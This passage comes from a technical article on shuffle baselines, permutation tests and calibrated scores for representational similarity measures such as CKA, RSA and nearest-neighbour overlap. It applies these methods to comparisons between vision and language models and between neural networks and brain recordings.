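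Taking the responses in each comparison from separate scanning runs removes the noise they would otherwise share. Schütt and colleagues recommend a cross-validated distance, which combines separate measurements of the difference between two stimuli so that independent noise averages out. Cai and colleagues consider comparisons between runs only a partial solution, and some experiments need to compare conditions within a run. Their alternative, Bayesian RSA, models the raw recordings and their noise instead of first estimating a response to each condition. It greatly reduces the bias but does not eliminate it when the signal is very weak.

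### Several measures on the same shuffled pairs

Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues also ran a shuffle test on several measures that use pairing. They made 32 comparisons, covering four models, two benchmarks and four depths in each network, and shuffled the text-video pairs 1,000 times for each. Linear CKA, neighbour overlap and the cosine margin (the average cosine similarity of matched pairs minus that of unmatched pairs) were higher for the true pairing than for all 1,000 shuffles in every comparison. Held-out Procrustes error was lower for the true pairing than for all 1,000 shuffles in 31 of the 32.

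Retrieval beat every shuffle in only 26 comparisons and was significant at the 5% level in 27. Most of the failures were in earlier layers of two models, where the other measures could detect a relationship between texts and videos that was too weak for finding the right video. Suppose matched pairs have an average cosine only 0.01 higher than unmatched pairs, while individual cosines vary by 0.05. A thousand pairs are enough to detect that difference reliably, but many wrong videos will still rank above the right one.

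The 32 comparisons reuse the same models and videos at several depths, so they aren't fully independent. They also can't show which measure has the smallest baseline, because any constant offset is in both the real and the shuffled scores and doesn't affect whether the real score is higher.

The table gives the average score after a full shuffle, where $n$ is the number of stimuli, $r$ the number of independent columns, and $\beta_x$ and $\beta_y$ the effective dimensions.

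| Measure | Uses pairing? | Shuffle baseline | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | No | Same as the intact score | Use a measure that needs paired rows |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | Only if $r<n-1$ | $r/(n-1)$, for the wider table | Keep a few main directions |
| Regression scored on the fitted stimuli | Only if $r<n-1$ | $r/(n-1)$, for the predictors | Score on held-out stimuli |
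| Procrustes coefficient | Yes | About $0.85\sqrt{d/(n-1)}$ for noise with $d$ columns per table | Fit the rotation on other stimuli and compare with shuffled pairs |
| Biased CKA | Yes | $\sqrt{\beta_x\beta_y}/(n-1)$ | Debiased CKA |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Yes | $k/(n-1)$ | Keep $k$ small and fixed |
| RSA with correlation | Yes | 0 | Use separate runs to avoid shared noise |

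## From a shuffle baseline to a significance test and a corrected score

A shuffle baseline is an average, so an unrelated pair of systems will often score slightly above it by chance. To judge whether an intact score is too high to be explained by chance, a researcher also needs the spread of the shuffled scores. A permutation test uses that spread to compute a p-value, and the same shuffles can be used to compute a corrected score.

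### The permutation test

The null hypothesis is that the two systems' responses have no relationship beyond what each table contains on its own. If it is true and the rows are exchangeable, the observed order of the rows is no more likely than any other. The researcher computes the score $s$ on the intact tables, computes it again after each of $K$ full shuffles, and counts the shuffled scores that are at least as high as $s$:

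$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{shuffled scores}\ge s\}}{K+1}.$$

The added 1 counts the observed order. Without it, a score higher than every shuffled score would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(K+1)$, which is 0.05 for 19 shuffles and about 0.002 for 500.

Under the null hypothesis, the intact score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $K+1$ scores. A p-value of 0.05 or less therefore occurs at most 5% of the time, whatever the measure, the number of stimuli or the distribution of the responses. This guarantee can fail if the stimuli come in groups or follow one another in time, because the rows are then not exchangeable.

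Mantel introduced a test of this kind in 1967. He correlated the entries of two distance matrices and judged the result by permutation, which is also how a shuffle test for RSA works. For the RV coefficient, statisticians derived formulas for the distribution of chance scores, but Josse and Holmes report that these are accurate only with more than about 300 observations. Trying every order is impractical beyond about 15 rows, which have 1.3 trillion possible orders, so researchers usually draw a random sample of shuffles. They can also fit a smooth curve to the exact mean, variance and skewness of the shuffled scores, which have known formulas. This needs no shuffling and can give p-values below $1/(K+1)$, the smallest possible with $K$ random shuffles.

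When the test works on a Gram or dissimilarity matrix, each shuffle must reorder the rows and columns in the same way, because row $i$ and column $i$ belong to the same stimulus. Reordering only the rows moves the self-comparisons off the diagonal, and the result is no longer the Gram matrix of any set of responses. For biased CKA, row-only shuffles average exactly zero instead of the true baseline, because each column of a centred Gram matrix sums to zero. With 720 stimuli and effective dimensions of 100, two unrelated systems score about 0.14, while row-only shuffles give scores around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.0014, so every unrelated pair would look overwhelmingly significant.

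### Significance, excess and calibrated score

Suppose a network layer and a brain area have a biased CKA of 0.30 on 720 images. The researcher runs 500 full shuffles. The shuffled scores average 0.248, about 95% of them fall below 0.25, and none reaches 0.30.

As a yes-or-no test, these shuffles give $p=0.002$, so the pairing matters. Subtracting their mean gives an excess of 0.052. Gröger and colleagues propose a calibrated score, which measures how far the intact score lies above a threshold $\tau$ as a share of the distance from $\tau$ to the highest possible score:

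$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Here the corrected score is $(0.30-0.25)/(1-0.25)$, or 0.07. A corrected score of zero means the raw score is within the range that shuffled data usually give, and perfect similarity still scores 1.

To find $\tau$, the researcher sorts the shuffled scores and the intact score into one list. With 500 shuffles and a significance level $\alpha$ of 5%, $\tau$ is the 476th smallest of the 501 values. With fewer than 19 shuffles at the same $\alpha$, $\tau$ is the highest value, so the calibrated score can't exceed zero even when the similarity is strong.

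The p-value is a poor measure of the size of a similarity. An intact score of 0.26 would also exceed all 500 shuffled scores and get $p=0.002$, but its calibrated score would be only 0.013. Adding stimuli also narrows the spread of the shuffled scores, so even a very weak relationship eventually becomes significant. Josse and Holmes call significance alone "not informative enough". They give the example of an adjusted RV coefficient that corrects for the baseline but has exactly the same p-value as the ordinary coefficient, because the adjustment changes the scores without changing their order.

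The calibrated score does measure size, but it depends on the chosen significance level. A stricter level raises $\tau$ and lowers the score, especially when there are few stimuli. With 20 stimuli and effective dimensions of 5, shuffled scores average 0.26 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. If they follow a normal distribution, an intact score of 0.40 gives a calibrated score of 0.10 at the 10% level, 0.08 at the 5% level and 0.02 at the 1% level. In the example with 720 images, the same change of level moves the calibrated score by only about 0.002.

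Gröger and colleagues also tested other corrections. Subtracting the mean removed the inflation, and so did using the mean in place of $\tau$ in the formula. They found that dividing the excess by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores was less reliable, because those scores are skewed for some measures. The result also grows with the number of stimuli, so it indicates the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the similarity.

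### Choosing the best of many layers

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Taking the highest score raises the result even for unrelated models, because the highest of many chance scores is above their average.

Gröger and colleagues simulated two models with 2 to 128 layers each, where every layer was independent random noise with eight times as many columns as stimuli. The highest linear CKA across pairs of layers rose with the number of layers. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest calibrated score didn't remove the rise, since at the 5% level about one unrelated pair in 20 exceeds its own threshold and gets a positive score. Two 2-layer models have four pairs, so the chance of at least one positive score is about 19%. With two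 128-layer models, about 800 of the 16,384 pairs would have positive scores.

The solution is to repeat the search in every shuffle. Each time, the researcher applies the same reordering of the stimuli to all the layers of one model, recomputes every layer-pair score and keeps the highest. The researcher then uses the highest scores from all the shuffles to set the threshold. In the simulation, scores calibrated this way stayed stable however many layers the models had. Statisticians call this method maxT, and it comes from work by Westfall and Young in 1993.

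All layers need the same reordering because neighbouring layers respond similarly. A reordering that happens to give one layer a high score will tend to do so for the next layer too. Reordering each layer separately would remove this correlation and give the search more independent chances of a high score, making the threshold too strict.

### Do vision and language models converge as they grow?

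Gröger and colleagues developed this method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. The main evidence was that more capable language models, when processing image captions, shared more nearest neighbours with vision models processing the corresponding images.

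The reanalysis used 1,024 images with text from Wikipedia and paired each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. For each pair, Gröger and colleagues took the highest score over all layers and calibrated it with 500 shuffles. They then correlated the scores with a ranking of the language models by capability.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
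|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a radial basis function | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The p-values could not have shown this contrast, because all 204 pairs were significant at the 5% level with both CKA and mutual nearest neighbours, and most had the lowest attainable p-value. Vision and language models therefore do resemble each other on CKA, but the evidence that this resemblance grows with capability weakened. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique of the hypothesis, suggests that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. That explanation fits the growth of the CKA scores better than it fits the alignment itself, which was above chance in every pair.

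Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which stimuli are neighbours but not on their overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and write that it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic one. Two systems with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but the converse is not true. The original study's main measure was mutual nearest neighbours, so the calibration left its central evidence almost unchanged.

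They also conclude that the distances between neighbours don't match across models, because CKA with a very narrow radial basis function fell to about zero after calibration. This test is weak because, with a narrow enough function, each stimulus is similar only to itself. Both systems then have nearly the maximum effective dimension, and CKA is close to 1 however the stimuli are paired. The raw scores were indeed close to 1, which suggests that the measure could not have detected matching distances even if there were any.

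### Thresholds from the wrong layer

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed reply so far, argues that calibration can remove a real CKA trend. It found that the pair of layers with the highest shuffle baseline sets the threshold for a best-layer score, even if a different pair has the highest intact score.

In the BLOOMZ family of language models, the highest baseline was usually in the first two layers, while the best match to a vision model was usually near the last layer. From the smallest model to the largest, the best score rose from 0.336 to 0.384 and the threshold rose from 0.135 to 0.184, so calibration cancelled the gain. The best-matching layers had thresholds of only 0.107 to 0.121. When Shi and colleagues subtracted those instead, most of the trend with size returned.

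They repeated the analysis in three other families. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and similarity, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Language models | Best layer, biased CKA, raw | Best layer, biased CKA, calibrated | Last layer, biased CKA, calibrated | Best layer, debiased CKA, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 | 1.00 | −0.38 |
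| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

With the layer fixed in advance, calibrated CKA rose with model size in all four families, so Shi and colleagues consider the question of global convergence open. Mismatched layers alone don't explain the LLaMA-1 results, however. In that family, the highest baselines and the best matches were both in late layers, and debiased CKA fell with model size even before calibration. But LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three models each, too few to establish a trend.

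The number of layers seems to matter less than Gröger and colleagues suggest. For LLaMA-1, the threshold was typically 0.0018 above the highest baseline. Bavaud's variance formula gives almost the same distance for a single pair of layers, with no search. In the simulation with 128 layers, every layer had the same baseline, so only the number of layers could raise the best score. In real networks, baselines differ between layers by much more than the search adds.

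Results for debiased CKA also conflict. Calibration should hardly affect this measure, because its baseline is zero for every pair of layers. Shi and colleagues prove that its standard deviation over all shuffles is exactly $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$ for any two systems, or 0.0014 for 1,024 stimuli. In 187 model pairs, calibration changed its correlation with capability only from 0.37 to 0.36, whereas Gröger and colleagues report a fall from 0.65 to −0.01 with the same estimator. Until someone explains the difference, the debiased result is poor evidence against global convergence.

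The original study clipped extreme activations before comparing models, and the later studies did the same. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the middle layers of larger BLOOMZ models became less similar to vision models on both CKA and mutual nearest neighbours. The choice of preprocessing can therefore reverse the trend even on mutual nearest neighbours, where the trend had remained after calibration.

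### Neighbours, distances and larger image sets

CKA is a global measure that uses distances, while mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure that uses only the identity of the neighbours. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences. They linked all the stimuli in each system into a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the shortest total length that connects everything, and counted the links that the two trees shared. With the same calibration and the same number of model pairs, this overlap also grew with capability. They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

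The tree is a doubtful measure of global structure because it always links each stimulus to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models. This would also explain why tree overlap and neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.968 in the data of You and colleagues.

Their evidence on distances is more informative. They gave each shared link less weight the more its relative length differed between the two systems. When a 1% difference cut the weight to 37%, about 6% of the original alignment remained for both measures. Some drop was inevitable, but alignment also rose less steeply with capability as the weighting became stricter. This supports the view that models agree on neighbours more than on distances, without relying on the narrow radial basis function.

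*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) questions what the shared neighbours mean. For its main pair of a vision and a language model, overlap among the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with fifteen million. Chance alone doesn't explain the original overlap, and the measure doesn't always fall sharply on large sets. Overlap between models of the same kind at most halved over a range where the overlap of the single nearest neighbour between vision and language fell fiftyfold. The paper attributes the drop to the models agreeing mainly on broad categories. In a small, varied set, the nearest neighbours of a dog photograph may just be the other dogs. In a set of millions, finding the same neighbours requires agreement on much finer details.

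Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to scale, since a stimulus's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger set. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stayed nearly stable. The two explanations are compatible, because both imply that agreement is better at a coarse scale than at a fine one. Calibration can't reveal the fall in overlap, because chance overlap shrinks even faster. In a test by Shi and colleagues, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384, while its ratio to chance rose from about 2 to about 14.

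### Calibration or an analytic correction

For CKA, a researcher can choose between calibrating the biased score and computing the debiased one. Gröger and colleagues found close agreement between the two on simulated tables with 1,024 rows, both with and without a shared signal. When the two systems have the same effective dimension, the formula that links debiased CKA to the biased score reduces to

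$$\frac{s-b}{1-b},$$

where $b$ is the shuffle baseline. This is the calibrated score with $b$ in place of $\tau$, and the two are nearly equal when there are many stimuli.

Debiased CKA and the calibrated score agree less closely when the two systems' effective dimensions differ. With 1,024 stimuli and effective dimensions of 10 and 500, a debiased CKA of 0.20 corresponds to a calibrated score of about 0.15. Two systems with such different dimensions can't reach a biased CKA of 1, but the calibrated score still uses 1 as its maximum. Debiased CKA is better for comparing a low-dimensional brain area with a high-dimensional network layer.

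Debiased CKA also needs only one computation, while calibration needs $K+1$. The difference in running time is usually small, because a shuffle only relabels the Gram matrices. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles, which on an older graphics card took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for linear CKA and 52 milliseconds for mutual nearest neighbours. CCA and Procrustes take much longer because each shuffle requires a new matrix decomposition, so the Procrustes reanalysis covered only 48 of the 204 model pairs.

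Calibration works for any measure with a known maximum, even one without an analytic correction, such as Procrustes, whose baseline has only an approximate formula for random noise. For mutual nearest neighbours, the average chance score has an exact formula, so it can be subtracted without shuffling, but shuffling is still needed to find the threshold.

A search over layers needs a shuffle test even with debiased CKA. Each pair of layers has an average chance score of zero, but the highest of many chance scores is usually positive. Because all the pairs have the same baseline, a high baseline in an unrelated layer can't set the significance threshold, the way it did for biased CKA in the BLOOMZ models. A researcher can therefore report the best debiased score as the size of the similarity and use the highest score from each shuffle to test whether it exceeds chance.

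## What the shuffle should leave intact: categories, time and repeated stimuli

A full shuffle breaks every kind of match between two systems, so a score above its baseline shows only that the systems are related in some way. They may match on individual images, or only on which images show animals. A restricted shuffle can separate these cases because it moves rows only within chosen groups or blocks, which keeps the groups or blocks themselves matched. The null hypothesis then allows for similarity that comes from these remaining matches, as well as from each table's own properties.

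The structure of the data also limits which shuffle is suitable. Rows from recordings over time or from repeated stimuli are usually not exchangeable under a full shuffle, so unrelated systems can look significantly similar when tested against one.

### Two categories among four images

In the earlier example, two units both respond 3, 1, −1 and −3 to the same four images. Suppose the first two images show animals and the last two show tools. Only four orders keep every response within its category.

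| Second unit's responses | Correlation | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, −1, −3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, −1, −3 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 3, 1, −3, −1 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 1, 3, −3, −1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

These scores average 0.66, against 0.33 for a full shuffle. Two units that agree on the categories but match individual images only by chance would therefore score twice the full-shuffle mean.

The average has a general form. Split each centred table into the category means, $X_B$ and $Y_B$, and the deviations from those means. A shuffle within categories leaves the means in place and scrambles only the deviations, so the average biased CKA is

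$$b_{\text{within}}=\frac{\lVert X_B^\top Y_B\rVert^2+\sum_g \operatorname{tr}(K_g)\operatorname{tr}(L_g)/(n_g-1)}{\lVert K\rVert\,\lVert L\rVert},$$

where $K_g$ and $L_g$ are the Gram matrices of the deviations in category $g$, which has $n_g$ images. In the example this is $(256+8)/400$, or 0.66 again. The second term in the numerator comes from accidental covariances and shrinks as the categories get larger. The first term is real agreement on the categories, and more images do not reduce it.

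Four images are too few for any test, but the same thing happens in larger sets. Suppose two units respond to 100 images, half of each unit's variance lies between the two categories, and the units agree on nothing else. Their correlation is about 0.5 and their CKA about 0.25. Under a full shuffle, correlations have a standard deviation of 0.1, so this result is five standard deviations from chance. Debiased CKA would also be clearly positive, because it averages zero only over full shuffles. A within-category shuffle gives a baseline CKA of about 0.25, the same as the observed score, and so shows no sign of agreement on individual images.

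A shuffle within categories changes nothing if each category has only one stimulus. Murphy and colleagues, for example, used one photograph for each of 720 kinds of object, so they would need to shuffle within broader groups, such as animals, food and vehicles.

### Dogs and cars

*The Re-Align Hackathon* (2026), a competition at the ICLR 2026 Workshop on Representational Alignment, showed how much categories matter in practice. It had two tasks, both scored with CKA. The Blue Team had to find the 20 vision models with the most similar representations, and the Red Team had to find 1,000 images on which the models differed most.

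*Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, a report on the Red Team's task, explains why collecting varied and unusual images fails. Nearly all of the roughly 141 models can classify ImageNet photographs, so they represent dogs differently from cars and furniture. These shared distinctions appear as large blocks in the Gram matrices. Centring doesn't remove the blocks, and they dominate the score.

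*Dogs aren't Cars*, which describes winning entries to both tasks, makes the same argument and restricts the images to dog breeds. With this restriction, the models' representations were much less similar. In the other task, the most similar models were those with the lowest capacity, rather than those from the architecture family that recent work had favoured as a candidate for universal representations. The paper's explanation is that a small model can represent little beyond the categories it needs for the task.

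Agreement on categories alone can bring CKA close to 1. Suppose two networks each put 90% of their variance on one direction that separates dogs from cars, and spread the remaining 10% evenly over ten directions within the categories. If they agree only on the categories, CKA is $0.81/0.811$, or 0.999. Perfect agreement on every image would raise it only to 1. Computed on the dogs alone, CKA would be about 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

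Restricting the images and shuffling within categories therefore give different information. A score computed only on dogs measures, at full scale, how similar the networks are on dogs, but not on cars. A within-category shuffle keeps the whole image set and can detect agreement beyond the categories. In the example, a permutation test would easily detect a gap of 0.001 because the shuffled scores barely vary, but the gap would not show how strong the agreement is. A third option is to subtract each category's mean from its rows, compute CKA on what remains, and shuffle within categories. This uses all the images and keeps the categories from dominating the score.

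ImageNet labels each dog breed as a separate class, so a set of dog images with several photographs per breed still has categories, only finer ones. *Dogs aren't Cars* therefore overstates the effect of restricting the images to dogs when it says this "removes the categorical signal entirely". To show agreement on individual photographs, a researcher would have to shuffle within breeds.

A restricted shuffle also cannot control for a grouping that nobody has thought of. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* uses simulations to show that two systems can classify objects in qualitatively different ways and still get a high RSA score. This happens when the images contain a confound whose pattern of similarities matches the objects', for example when similar objects tend to have similar backgrounds. The paper proposes changing the images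 to remove the confound.

### Why free shuffles fail on time series

In a continuous recording, neighbouring samples resemble each other, and two smooth signals can line up by chance for long stretches. Suppose two unrelated signals have 1,000 samples each, and every sample is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise. The variance of their correlation is about 9.5 times what it would be for independent samples, which gives a standard deviation of 0.10. A full shuffle removes the smoothness of one signal, so the correlations after shuffling have a standard deviation of only 0.03. About half of such unrelated pairs would be significant at the 5% level when tested against the shuffled correlations.

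The average scores are also too high. Biased CKA averages about 0.0095 for these pairs, compared with a shuffle baseline of 0.001. Debiased CKA averages about 0.0085 rather than zero, because its sum still includes each sample's neighbours, which are nearly copies of it.

A circular shift preserves the smoothness. It moves every row of one table $d$ places later and wraps the rows that fall off the end around to the beginning. Both recordings keep their internal order, and only their alignment changes. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) used all possible shifts to compare 14 models of EEG, the electrical activity recorded from the scalp. Six people had watched three hours of a television series, which the researchers cut into windows of 5 to 10 seconds. With $n$ windows there are $n$ possible alignments, including the true one, so the smallest possible p-value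 is $1/n$.

Their neighbour-overlap scores, with five neighbours per window, show how much smoothness can contribute. Let $a_\ell$ be the share of one system's neighbour links that point $\ell$ windows ahead, and $b_\ell$ the same share for the other system. The average overlap over all circular shifts is

$$k\sum_\ell a_\ell b_\ell.$$

If each window is equally likely to link to any other, this equals the usual baseline of $k/(n-1)$, or 0.005 for 1,080 windows. If instead one in five of each window's neighbours is the window just before or just after it, the baseline is about 0.10, twenty times as high, even if the two systems respond to entirely different things in the programme.

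This effect changed one of their conclusions, about whether the models converge with scale. The raw overlap between the FEMBA family of EEG models and the image network DINOv2 rose with the size of the EEG model, but the circular-shift baseline rose at about the same rate. Most scores were still above the baseline, though the excess did not grow consistently with size. Waehner and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared fMRI recordings from the same viewers with vision and language models.

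EEG models from different families resembled each other well beyond what shared smoothness would explain. All 78 pairs exceeded the baseline on neighbour overlap, and 75 did on CKA. However, both models in each pair had processed the same recordings, without artefact removal. An eye blink affects both models' vectors at the same moment, and a circular shift misaligns these effects just as it misaligns two responses to the same scene. Either shared blinks or shared responses to the scene could therefore raise a score above the baseline.

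### Which shifts are valid

Circular shifts are exchangeable only if the recording's statistical properties stay the same throughout. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026), which uses circular shifts to find links between time series, warns that an "exact" circular-shift test is exact only in the sense that it tries every shift. Drift is the most obvious violation of the exchangeability condition. Two unrelated signals that both rise steadily through a session have a CKA of 1 when aligned and 0.25 when one is shifted by half the session. No shift scores as high as the true alignment, so the test always gives its lowest possible p-value unless the researcher removes the drift first.

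Small shifts cause a different problem because they leave the recordings almost aligned. In *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) studied how well EEG tracks speech in 121 people who listened to a 15-minute story. They reconstructed features of the speech from the EEG and correlated each reconstruction with the real feature in windows as short as one second. The loudness contour of speech still resembles itself when shifted by up to about 2.5 seconds in either direction. A circular shift within a five-second window can't move it further than that, so every shifted copy stays partly aligned with the original. After shifting, the correlations averaged above zero, and their distribution had a second peak at high values.

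Geirnaert and colleagues compared four ways of making chance data and concluded that each corresponds to a different null hypothesis. Random shuffling gave by far the narrowest distribution, for the reason described above. Phase scrambling keeps the strength of each frequency but randomises its timing, and it gave a broad distribution. They preferred misalignment, which pairs the reconstruction with real speech from another part of the recording. That speech has its own rhythm and pauses, unlike a shifted copy, so the chance scores also reflect how much natural speech varies.

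Their argument against circular shifts applies mainly to short windows. They estimate that 100 independent shifts of the loudness contour require at least 4.25 minutes of data, and Waehner and colleagues had three hours. With 1,080 ten-second windows, a researcher could also restrict the shifts to multiples of 12 windows, or two minutes. That leaves 90 positions, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.011. The test remains valid because combining any two of these shifts gives another shift in the set.

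### Block shuffles and trials

A block shuffle cuts the recording into blocks longer than the time over which its values stay correlated, then reorders the blocks while keeping the order within each one. It allows far more arrangements than circular shifts do, since thirty blocks have more than $10^{32}$ possible orders and 1,080 windows have only 1,080 shifts. However, it introduces an artificial jump at each boundary between blocks.

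If the blocks are trials of an experiment, the shuffle also preserves whatever happens at the same point in every trial. Hosseini, Erturk and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Subject Modeling for Widefield Calcium Imaging via Atlas-Aligned Spatiotemporal Tokenization*, predicted mouse behaviour from optical recordings of activity across the cortex. To find the chance level, they shuffled the behaviour within each session 1,000 times and refitted a linear model. With shuffled data, the explained variance was still 0.23 in a visual decision task with a fixed sequence of events, but about zero in a lever-pulling task with looser timing.

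The model explained 0.51 of the variance in the visual task and 0.34 in the lever-pulling task. Despite the lower raw score, its margin over chance was larger for lever-pulling, at 0.34 compared with 0.28. The comparison is rough because the chance level came from a simpler decoder. Whether the visual task's 0.23 should count as chance depends on the claim. It reflects a real relationship between brain activity and the stage of the trial, but it gives no information about how the mouse's behavior differed between trials.

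For some questions, the right shuffle breaks up the rows. *CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks whether the joint activity of a group of neurons forms a ring or a torus. It shifts each neuron's recording by a different amount, which preserves each neuron's smoothness but destroys the coordination between neurons. A comparison of two systems has to keep whole rows together, but here the researcher wants to test the covariances within one table.

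### Shuffled train-test splits

Studies that predict brain responses by regression also use "shuffle" in an unrelated sense. In a shuffled split, researchers choose the held-out rows at random. Every row keeps its correct partner, so a shuffled split can raise the score, unlike a shuffle control.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, showed how large the increase can be. They reanalysed fMRI data from people who read passages of three or four sentences, with one scan per sentence. An influential earlier study had used shuffled splits on these data and reported that the language model GPT2-XL explained essentially all the variance not due to noise.

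Feghhi and colleagues built a rival model that contains no information about the words. They gave each sentence its own column, with a 1 for that sentence and 0 for all others, then blurred the columns within each passage. Sentences from the same passage therefore get similar rows, unrelated to those from other passages. With a shuffled split, a test sentence usually has neighbours from its own passage in the training data, so the regression can predict a response similar to theirs. This model outperformed GPT2-XL in both experiments in the dataset, and accounted for 82% of what GPT2-XL explained in one and 63% in the other.

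They then used contiguous splits, which keep each passage entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. This reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. Early and late layers had predicted best with shuffled splits, but middle layers predicted best with contiguous ones. The correlation across layers between the shuffled and contiguous scores was −0.929 in one experiment and −0.764 in the other. A researcher asking which layers are most like the brain would have reached opposite conclusions depending on the split.

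A block shuffle would have exposed the problem, but a full shuffle would not. If a researcher shuffles all the sentences and refits the rival model, neighbours in a passage no longer have similar responses and the score collapses, just as it would for a model that captured the text's meaning. In a block shuffle, swapping whole passages of equal length only changes which columns of the rival model correspond to which passage. The regression doesn't depend on column order, so the score stays exactly the same, which means all of it is baseline.

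The rival model's success shows that a model can score high under shuffled splits using only information about which sentences come from the same passage. The signal could still have something to do with language, because sentences in a passage share a topic as well as a few seconds of scanner time, and the model captures both.

Later work supports the warning. *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* covers a wider range of models, methods and datasets, and specifically criticises shuffled splits, among other methods. *LITcoder* (2025), which presents a software library for such studies, compares three kinds of split on two fMRI datasets of people listening to stories. Scores were substantially higher with shuffled splits than with contiguous ones, and trimming the samples next to each boundary lowered them further.

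Contiguous splits are now common, but block size is a compromise. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a benchmark of neural recordings from mice, alternates five-minute blocks of training and test data in one of its tasks, with 20-second gaps between them. Longer blocks leak less information, but they make the task harder because the activity changes over a session, so the test blocks are less like the training blocks.

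### Repeated presentations

Experimenters often show each image several times, so a table with one row per presentation has fewer independent rows than total rows. Suppose 100 images appear ten times each, both systems respond in the same way every time, and both have an effective dimension of 20. A full shuffle of the 1,000 rows gives a biased CKA of 0.02, but two unrelated systems would score about 0.20 because the table contains only 100 different responses. Debiased CKA would average about 0.19 for these systems, because it still compares each row with the nine other rows for the same image.

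The simplest remedy is to average the presentations of each image first. If the analysis needs them separately, the researcher can permute by group, moving all ten rows for one image together to another image's place. A group can trade places only with a group of the same size.

By the same reasoning, if a researcher claims that two systems organise categories alike, and expects this to hold for new categories, the units to permute are whole categories. Five categories have only 120 orders, whether each contains ten images or a thousand. Two categories have only two orders, so no result can be significant.

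Repeats also change the chance level in retrieval tasks. Wang, Wu and Liu (2026), in *BrainBind*, used the same television recordings as Waehner and colleagues and trained networks to match brain activity to the right video clip. The dataset has about four recordings of each clip, and any of them counts as correct. When the test data consisted of entire episodes, all the recordings of a clip were among the 6,480 candidates, so chance was 0.069%, not the 0.015% it would be with one correct answer per search. The fMRI system was right in 0.129% of searches, which is more than eight times the naive chance level but less than twice the correct one. The standard deviation across three runs was 0.073 percentage points.

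With a random split, the same kind of system was right 12.71% of the time, but each test clip had a 94% chance of also being in the training data, in another recording. Wang, Wu and Liu also ran a control with shuffled videos, and accuracy fell to zero, as it should. The control confirmed that the random-split score depended on the pairing, but it could not show that most of the score came from clips that were also in the training data.

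### An order for the baselines

No single baseline covers all of these cases. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) uses several controls, including circular shifts, block shuffles within stories and random features with matched smoothness, and compares each real score with the strongest control. A researcher comparing two representation matrices could use the following baselines, starting with those that preserve the least.

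1. Random numbers preserve only the size of each table. They show how high a score can get from the numbers of rows and columns. Real data often have a lower effective dimension, so with biased CKA a genuine match can score below this baseline.
2. Covariance-matched surrogates also preserve the way variance spreads over directions. A score above this baseline rules out effective dimension as the whole explanation.
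3. A full shuffle preserves every actual response, including outliers. If the rows are exchangeable, a score above it rules out everything that each table has on its own.
4. A within-group shuffle also preserves each row's category, passage or trial type. It rules out the possibility that the systems agree only on those groups.
5. A time shift preserves the order of each recording. It rules out shared smoothness, provided that drift is gone, but it breaks the match between categories and so can't replace a within-group shuffle.
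6. An untrained network with the same architecture preserves the stimuli and the correct pairing. If the trained network scores higher, similarities among the inputs and the architecture can't account for the whole score.

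## What a measure's success in the test does not show

A falling shuffle curve is not enough to show that two systems process stimuli in similar ways. The score falls when the researcher breaks the pairing, which shows only that it depends on which stimulus each system is responding to.

The first step is sound if the two tables don't share noise from the same recording session. The second step fails because two systems can respond to the same stimuli in related ways without doing anything similar with them. If two cameras photograph the same 720 objects, their pixel values will be strongly related, and shuffling one camera's pictures will destroy the relationship, whether or not either camera can recognise the objects.

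### Untrained networks and raw pixels

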